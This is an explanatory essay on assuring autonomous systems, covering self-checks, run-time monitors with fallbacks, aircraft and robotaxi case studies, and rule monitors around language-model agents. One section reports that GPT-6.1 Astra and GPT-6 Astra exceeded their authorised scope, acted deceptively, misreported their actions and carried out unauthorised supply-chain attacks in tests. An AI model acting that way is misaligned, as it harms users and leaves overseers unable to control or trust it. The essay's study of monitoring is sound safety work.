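Training can improve a system's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, and rewarded it more the closer that confidence was to the actual outcome. The reward was one minus the Brier term, 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, which is useful for deciding whether to start. It was much less able to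 tell a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task, which is the ability needed for deciding whether to stop.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with self-knowledge. In related experiments on recorded attempts, a formula using only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output predicted success better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. After controlling for those two quantities, the trained confidence still predicted success, but less well.

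### A million tasks

Even an accurate self-check can give disappointing results when the tasks it has to catch are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 is beyond the drone's ability. The check catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. In a million tasks, the results are:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the drone's ability (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Within its ability (999,000) | 19,980 | 979,020 |

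The 50 accepted tasks in the top row are false acceptances. There would be 1,000 without the check, so the check prevents most failures. But only 950 of the 20,930 refusals, or 4.5%, are warranted. An operator who investigates refusals will find more than 20 unwarranted ones for each warranted one, and may start to override the drone. For half the refusals to be warranted, the check would have to wrongly refuse fewer than one in 1,000 manageable tasks.

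Suppose the engineers improve the check and want to show with 95% confidence that it now misses fewer than 0.1% of the tasks beyond the drone's ability. By the same 3/p rule as for failure-free flights, they need to test it on about 3,000 such tasks, and it must catch every one. In ordinary operation, the drone would encounter that many in about three million tasks. The engineers can create difficult tasks on purpose, but only of kinds they have thought of.

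Operating records are also a poor guide to false refusals, because when the drone refuses a flight, nobody learns whether it could have completed it. To find out, testers have to make the drone attempt some of the flights it refused, in a simulator or somewhere a crash would do no harm.

### When one fault misleads both the action and the check

The 95% figure is an average, and the check may be unable to detect some causes of failure. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 tasks beyond the drone's ability, the battery is nearly empty but the gauge reads too high. The drone plans its route from that reading, and the self-check uses the same reading to approve the plan. The check misses all 100 of these tasks and 5% of the other 900, so 145 unsafe flights go ahead instead of 50. Engineers who tested the check by draining batteries with working gauges would not have found the problem.

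A flawed task model can cause the same error in a system's planning and its self-assessment. If the model leaves out headwinds, the drone plans too long a route, and its simulated flights wrongly show that the route is safe. Israelsen and colleagues warn that the data for their indicators come largely from the machine's own model of the task and may therefore be untrustworthy. They suggest testing the model against logs of real operation, and recalculating the outcome score whenever events during a task are very unlikely under the model. Neither method helps before the first flight in a new area, because there are no logs or events to compare with the model.

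Adding more judges does not help if they share the same weaknesses. Kaddour and colleagues found that when their three models predicted whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. When the models reviewed finished work and were told to look for faults, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared verdicts were correct. Agreement between similar models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, much as it was for separately written programs that failed together.

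A check is more likely to catch a bad gauge if it uses other information, such as the current the motors have drawn since take-off. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a self model could also describe what a sensor's data should look like. A charge reading that stays constant while the motors run would then reveal a fault. A reading that is 10% too high but falls at the normal rate would still pass.

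### Self-certification and its regress

Fisher and colleagues propose continuing the self-check throughout a machine's service life, because the machine and its surroundings will change after a regulator has approved it. Recalling the machine after every change would be wasteful, since some changes do not affect safety. Engineers take the safety model's limits from the original safety argument. If the machine has left these limits or is about to, it acts to stop the problem getting worse. A self-certifying machine can detect that its approval may no longer apply, but it cannot extend that approval.

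If the drone's planner is too complicated to trust without a check, a regulator may ask why anyone should trust the check. Adding a second check to verify the first would raise the same question.

A check can be much simpler than the task it examines. A drone's planner may compare thousands of routes, goals and weather forecasts, but a program that checks the chosen route only has to add up distances and confirm that the drone can reach a landing place from every point along it. Engineers can test such a program on every equivalence class of inputs, or prove it correct, and then they need no further check on its logic. They often put the check in a separate monitor that can override the controller.

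The reply works only when people can state exactly what to check. Reviewing software, for example, may require much of the same understanding as writing it. Kaddour and colleagues found that models were no better at judging finished work than at forecasting success beforehand, and perhaps slightly worse. Suvarna and colleagues showed models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the 100 command-line tasks and asked them to pick the attempt most likely to be correct. Picking at random would have succeeded on 42% of tasks, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have succeeded on 85%. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 64.6%. Qwen3.5-9B itself succeeded on 54.2%, so on many tasks it failed to recognise a correct solution that it had produced.

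The route checker also depends on an estimate of the drone's range. In Fisher and colleagues' design, software that predicts wear keeps the self model up to date, so even if engineers verified the checker before deployment, it will later use unverified figures.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent acting for someone also has to judge whether it is permitted to take its next action. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often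 than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. An overseer who relied on the model's own account would have missed some of these actions.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. It also reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described balancing persistence with staying in scope as difficult. Any self-check involves a similar trade-off, because a change that reduces false refusals can easily increase false acceptances. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

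The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations, this model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway. Its self-check was correct, but nothing forced the model to act on it. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

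Advance testing was informative here because the behaviour was common. A behaviour that occurs in 29.2% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in nine independent runs. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no such rate and rest largely on one report in *The Wall Street Journal*, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

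## Monitors with a scripted fallback

A self-check doesn't protect anyone if the system can ignore the result, as GPT-6 Astra did in some simulated runs. Run-time assurance prevents this by using a separate, simple monitor. A complex controller flies or drives the vehicle, and the monitor switches control to a simple fallback when a safety condition is about to fail. The complex controller can be a learned policy, a planner or a script too long to check. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces this design, known as the Simplex architecture, to work by Seto, Sha and others.

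In each cycle, the controller proposes an action, such as a new heading. The monitor reads the sensors and calculates whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if the action went ahead. If so, the action is allowed; otherwise, the fallback takes over and brakes, hovers or flies to a landing place.

The monitor can also intervene more gently. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching from shielding, in which the monitor rejects or alters a single action and leaves the controller in charge. One form of shielding limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Let h be a car's spare distance, meaning its distance from an obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. The shield allows any action that satisfies

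dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the margin may shrink by up to 10 metres per second when 10 metres remain, but by only 1 metre per second when 1 metre remains.

### Six premises

Suppose the cargo drone has a learned planner, a monitor that checks once a second whether an airport is within reach, and a fallback that flies to the nearest one. The argument that the drone never runs out of charge in the air has six premises:

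1. The flight begins in a state from which the fallback can land the drone safely.
2. The monitor's condition covers the harm in question.
3. The monitor's measurements are correct to within a known margin.
4. Whenever the monitor lets the planner continue, the drone stays safe until the next check and the fallback can still succeed then, whatever the planner does in between.
5. The switch works, and the planner cannot block it.
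6. Once in charge, the fallback keeps the drone safe until it lands.

If all six hold, the drone is safe for the whole flight. At each check, either the planner continues and the fallback can still succeed, or the fallback takes over and succeeds.

The safety argument does not depend on the planner working well. Engineers can therefore retrain the planner without repeating the argument, whereas a claim based on failure-free flights has to start again from zero after an update. Further tests of the planner show how often the fallback will interrupt it, but they add nothing to the safety claim, so it is better to test the monitor, the fallback and the measurements.

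The fourth premise is easy to get wrong because the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, which may be long before anything looks dangerous. If reaching the nearest airport uses 15% of the battery's charge, a monitor that switches at 10% switches too late.

### Thirty metres on a dry road

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its fallback is full braking. If the brakes take τ seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate b, it needs a distance of

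d = vτ + v² / (2b)

to stop. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. The monitor must act at least 30 metres before the obstacle. If it checks ten times a second, it must allow another 1.5 metres for the distance the car covers between checks. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 metres.

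An engineer can prove that a car that starts to brake at distance d always stops in time. The theorem holds on both roads, but the monitor needs a value for b, and no sensor measures how hard a car could brake. Suppose the monitor uses the dry value on the wet road. The proof is still valid, but its third premise is false. The monitor acts at 30 metres, the car has 22.5 metres left when the brakes respond, and it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 2.5 × 22.5), or about 10.6 metres per second.

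The monitor could always assume a wet road. On dry roads, it would brake for obstacles up to 52.5 metres away when 30 metres would do. To come within 30 metres of an obstacle without triggering the monitor, the car would have to slow to about 11 metres per second. Alternatively, the car could estimate b from the temperature, the rain or how its wheels slipped when it last braked. Engineers would then have to test that estimate on many roads, and the evidence for it would be statistical. If the estimate were 5 but the true braking rate were 4.5, the monitor would trigger at 30 metres when the car needed 32.5 metres to stop.

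Some situations have no safe fallback. A pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead of this car leaves it too little room to stop on either road. If its camera cannot detect obstacles more than 40 metres away, full braking cannot stop the car in time on the wet road, so the monitor would have to keep its speed below 13 metres per second before any obstacle appears. A single-engined drone whose engine fails far out at sea cannot reach land, whatever its monitor does. Engineers can deal with that hazard only by choosing another route or another aircraft.

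### Hazards outside the monitor's condition

A monitor can react only to conditions that people have specified and that sensors measure. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the software's description of a scene. The later steps may then be formally correct given that description, even though it doesn't match the real scene.

Zheng and colleagues want designers to place an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties between the neural network and the rest of the system, so that monitors can check more conditions. A monitor could then check "pedestrian within 30 metres" instead of patterns of active units in the network. They also want to use tests to set thresholds that cannot be derived by proof, such as how uncertain the network may become before the fallback takes over. They warn that a threshold set this way is not a guarantee. Their paper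 is a research agenda, with no experiments to show how well this would work, and it lists the gap between the description and the physical world as an open problem.

An attacker can distort measurements more than any random error would. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which concerns learned control of mobile networks, considers when a monitor with corrupted inputs can still evaluate its switching condition. Suppose an attacker adds 25 metres to one of a car's two distance readings. A monitor that averages them would calculate 42.5 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away. It could use the smaller reading instead, but then the attacker could stop the car at will by lowering one. A monitor with three sensors can use the middle reading, a defence unavailable with a single sensor. If the attacker controls at most one of the three, the middle reading always lies between two uncorrupted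 readings or equals one of them.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The longest record in service comes from the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines satellite positions with a digital map of the terrain. According to Aviation Today (2018), the system takes control once it is too late for a pilot to react, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back. The complex controller here is the human pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented, so the record is evidence about a monitor and a fallback but not about their use with a learned policy.

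Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours during development and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If every recovery had succeeded, the 3/p rule would put the chance of failure below about 0.2% per recovery in similar conditions. Testers could collect this evidence in a few months of flying because they triggered the emergency deliberately, whereas waiting for pilots to lose consciousness would have taken decades.

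*Auto GCAS*, by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flights into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number of times it activated too late, activated wrongly or should have activated and didn't.

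Unnecessary activations were a central concern, because a pilot who flies low on purpose can't work with a system that keeps pulling the aircraft up. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists as a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Under this rule, the system should switch to the fallback as late as possible, but the fourth premise requires it to switch while the fallback can still succeed. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) argues that researchers have studied unnecessary activations too little, and proposes a version of the shrinking-margin shield to avoid them.

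Civil aircraft may also adopt automatic ground collision avoidance. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an experimental version on a light aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. The aircraft made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, some only 500 feet above the ground, with few unnecessary activations. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect record over that many hours would support only the claim that the system fails no more than about once every 20 hours.

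Other designs try to reduce interruptions by having the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one so that fewer fallbacks are needed. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this sharing to perception, the part of a system that recognises objects. But engineers must then show that information from the unverified side cannot cause errors in the verified side.

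### A taxiing aircraft guided by a camera

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a design by the aerospace company Collins for a learned component. The component is a neural network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. For safety, the aircraft must stay on the paved surface and must not stop unnecessarily on a runway.

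Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. The first adds up velocities from satellite navigation, the second detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The third needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A selector therefore uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence at the time.

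A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops less often. A fourth monitor, which checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, lets the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

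The team deliberately trained two poor networks, one on only morning images, which they ran at four in the afternoon, and another on afternoon images, which they ran at noon. In both cases, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how often it intervened or how close the aircraft came to the edge, so the demonstration shows only that the arrangement can catch one known kind of defect.

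He also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because a painted line and a satellite position offer other ways to measure the same distance, and stopping is usually safe. Collision avoidance is harder. Cofer (2023) reports in slides that formal analysis showed a Boeing collision avoidance network failing to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor that detected the error only at that point might leave the fallback no time to turn.

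Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan. In 2025, engineers fed the aircraft simulated airport traffic and digital instructions. According to Boeing (2025), the crew accepted the instructions and then carried them out manually, and in normal use pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft. Because the tests relied on human pilots as the monitor and the fallback, they give little evidence about automatic monitors or fallbacks.

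NASA has flight-tested a system closer to the cargo drone (Ancel and colleagues, 2024). Its onboard software, built on run-time assurance, estimated risks such as losing control. In a second set of tests, the software also commanded the aircraft to respond to hazards.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which experimental software can take the controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) studied the hazards of letting a neural network fly in formation with a crewed aircraft while run-time assurance limited what it could do. One limit was that the follower had to stay out of a zone behind the leader because of jet wash. Analysts using this method consider how each command, including one from the fallback, could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. For example, a sudden avoidance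 turn close to another aircraft could itself cause a collision.

In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that learned controllers had flown the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, and DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

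Even 21 flawless flights by unchanged software would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than about one flight in seven. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the programme. The case for flying the software therefore had to depend on the limits around the controllers and on the pilots. Because pilots were on board, the flights are also weak evidence for what an automatic fallback could do alone.

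### Faults in the monitor

A monitor is itself a program, and the argument fails if that program is wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short specification, and Copilot translates it into the C code that runs on the vehicle. For each monitor, the tool proves that the code and the specification give the same outputs for the same inputs at every step.

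The tool found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the translated code gave the sign of zero as 1, although the specification defined it as 0. Others led to incorrect code or unsafe use of memory. Copilot's developers have fixed them all.

One of the monitors checks whether a drone is too close to another aircraft. It calculates the time until they are closest as

t = −(s · v) / (v · v),

where s is the other aircraft's relative horizontal position and v its relative velocity. For an aircraft 3,000 metres ahead that closes at 100 metres per second, t is 30 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm if both the horizontal and the vertical separation are below their limits or soon will be. The tool proved the main requirement, that code and specification raise the alarm in exactly the same cases, in less than a second.

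The limits are inputs to the monitor, so the proof would still hold if somebody set them all to zero. The proof also treats decimal arithmetic as a black box. The code performs the same operations in the same order as the specification, but the result could still contain a rounding error. Scott and colleagues also have to trust the C compiler, and their tool checks code compiled without the optimisations that engineers may later turn on.

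Another of these monitors has flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where it warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. To justify flying it, the team combined the proof with randomised tests to check that the monitor would not crash and would use limited time and memory. The researchers built the tool in just under a year, and their evidence is much stronger than anyone has for a large learned policy. This was possible because the monitor is small and has an exact specification.

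### Rules around language model agents

Engineers can also put a monitor around an agent built on a language model. The monitor checks each proposed action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the usual fallback is to refuse any action that fails the check. Refusing is often safe, but an agent that has to stop halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) expands the rules during use, because nobody can list all the necessary ones in advance. The software turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the data, the recipient and the authorisation. A rule might block any message that sends confidential data outside the organisation. When the current rules give a wrong decision, a language model proposes changes, and a conventional program rejects any set in which two rules could give opposite decisions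 on the same action. For example, a rule that allows every email from a manager conflicts with the confidentiality rule, because a manager might send a confidential file to an outsider.

Passing this check does not give a rule any power. A rule that refuses every email is perfectly consistent if no other rule allows one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore activate a rule only after enough past cases support it. They count the cases in which the rule would have been right, s, and wrong, c, and describe its unknown error rate by the probability distribution

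Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s),

where α₀ and β₀ express the belief before any evidence. The rule becomes active if a high percentile of this distribution is below a set limit, and it loses its power if later cases push the percentile back up. Suppose both starting values are 1, the percentile is the 95th and the limit is a 10% error rate. A rule then needs 28 supporting cases and none against. With a limit of 1%, it needs 298, almost the same as the 300 failure-free tests that the 3/p rule requires.

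One experiment compared versions of the system on a mixture of three sets of test cases, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect decisions and falls with both missed dangers and unnecessary refusals. The full system scored about 0.86. Removing the consistency check lowered the score by 0.13. Removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03, but that requirement still prevented some errors that consistent rules would have made.

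The active rules eventually covered about 80% to 89% of actions, depending on the test set. For the rest, the system either gives no decision or asks a language model, whose answer carries no guarantee. Even where the rules apply, the guarantee covers only what happens after another language model has filled in the record. If that model labels a confidential file as public, the rule, correctly applied, allows the email and the file leaves the organisation. The rule depends on that label just as the car's monitor depends on its estimate of the road.

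### What regulators accept

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and contains no unintended functions. Cofer argues that engineers cannot show that a neural network has no unintended functions, because they cannot trace anything in its code back to a requirement. Run-time assurance offers a way to avoid this problem, since unintended functions can remain in the network if they cannot affect safety.

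The standards body ASTM adopted this arrangement for drones in F3269 in 2017. According to Cofer, the goal was a standard detailed enough for the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient. Operators could then keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. Part of the route to certification proposed by LeClair and colleagues also relies on separation, keeping collision avoidance functionally independent of the autopilot. Their report states that it is not FAA policy.

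Regulators also want evidence about the learned component itself. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combines statistical analysis with a run-time monitor to help meet the numerous assurance objectives that European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidelines set for systems based on machine learning. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing's taxi trials were part of a joint project with EASA to establish what the requirements should be.

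*GURU* (2026) reports that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard. It describes both that standard and the existing aviation guidance as placing learned components in a development process with independent verification. A monitor can therefore support an application for approval, but a developer should not expect it to replace evidence about how the network was trained and tested.

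UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a similar fallback in cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. The regulation applies whether the car's software is scripted or learned, and it does not require a separately verified controller to perform the manoeuvre. A car that stops in a motorway lane, as scripted, may face a new danger, and some fallbacks have caused harm in service.

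## Fleet records and accident investigations

Once driverless cars are in service, their operators can calculate a failure rate by counting crashes over millions of miles. Investigators can work out why a particular car failed, which crash counts seldom show, but they can't get a failure rate from a single case.

### 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record and updates it regularly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

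| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas the published figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

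Chance could have affected a count as small as three. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent, rare events occur over a given distance. For three crashes, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8. If the cars' long-run average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even 8.8 is 85% below 58, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

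Luck can matter much more in a single city. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance, but by chance they would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo's fleet has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take to show that a system matches the human death rate, but their figure assumes that nobody dies during those miles and that the system never changes. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. It also combines the results of many software releases, because each release has too few miles to assess separately. The record therefore describes the average performance of past versions and gives only indirect evidence about the latest one.

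### The human benchmark

An error in the estimated crash rate for human drivers could affect the comparison more than chance does. Waymo bases this benchmark on police crash records and total miles driven in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most.

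Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68 in its injury benchmark. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

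The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a self-driving car could beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The insurer Swiss Re led an earlier study of this kind, in collaboration with Waymo. The taxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves nobody inside to injure, but airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

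The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes almost no driving in snow, because the cities get little. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison is therefore evidence about one operating domain.

Waymo produced most of these figures itself, but outsiders can check them. The crash data come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download them. Kusano and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, which Waymo counts among its own publications. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious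 injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, but a higher rate of such crashes in Austin. Waymo's data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right because they cover different periods and the Institute's measure includes crashes without injuries.

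None of these studies can separate the effects of learned parts from those of scripted ones. A crash count measures the combined effect of the networks that recognise objects, any written rules, the maps, the staff who respond to requests from the cars and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. A poor network with a cautious rule could produce as few crashes as a good network without one. To separate their effects, Waymo would have to change one part on some of its cars and compare their crashes with those of the rest, or establish the cause of each crash.

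Fleet records are also not advance testing, because people were already riding in the cars. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human crashes are a good source of situations that people fail to handle, but they would not include situations that arise only with autonomous cars, such as a taxi waiting at a junction for a remote worker's permission to go.

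### A pull-over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent:

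| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane meet, but the taxi's software does not consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
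| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The taxi's behaviour before the impact depended partly on a trained network, which predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. The taxi sped up by about 8 mph while she was in its lane. She did leave the lane, but then came back into it. The taxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she returned.

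The pull-over was a scripted response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and commanded a pull-over. The report does not state whether written rules or a trained network classified the impact.

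Cruise attributed the error to the estimate the rule relied on, and wrote that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the company's corrected collision detection. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, partly because the taxi's body blocked the view of its laser sensors. It never detected that she was underneath, although her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout.

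Koopman also blames the rule that let the taxi move without human approval. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, although its software presumed that it might have hit a person. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. A rule that kept it still until one of them had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong estimate. Such a rule would also leave cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier blockages may have influenced the design.

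A cruder self-check limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made one wheel spin, and the software stopped the taxi in response to the wheel slip, still without recognising that anyone was there. Otherwise the taxi might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while it looked for a place to stop, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator.

Test driving would probably not have found this fault. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5% to 40%. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles.

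Engineers could have staged the case on a track in an afternoon by letting a car run over a dummy on the ground and checking that the car then stayed still. They needed to foresee only that a person might end up under the car, not the Nissan's involvement. A simulator could have run the test only if it reproduced the blocked sensors. Testing the post-collision rule alone would have missed the fault, because the rule worked as designed on the information it received.

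### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo stated in a filing to the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars' scripted response to a dark signal is to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may go.

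Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative conceded to the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

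Sensible requests for remote help can stop much of a fleet if there are too many for the staff to answer. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Each car drives for five minutes before it needs to ask. A hundred cars make at most 20 requests a minute, and each gets its answer quickly. Four hundred cars would make 80 a minute if they never had to wait. Since the staff can answer only 40, each car gets one answer every ten minutes on average and spends five of those minutes standing still, so about 200 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

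Waymo's designers had planned for a dark signal, but they had not foreseen so many cars requesting human help at once, and the system for handling those requests could not keep up. Whenever a car waited at a junction it could have crossed safely, its self-check had produced a false refusal. One false refusal wastes a few seconds, but hundreds together can delay a fire engine. Waymo has not explained whether written rules or a trained network determines when a car should request help.

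Tests with one car at a time would have gone well, however many were run, because the trouble came from cars competing for the same staff. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were also blocking one another, and that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. Engineers could have tested for this case by simulating both the cars and a limited number of remote workers in a city with every signal switched off.

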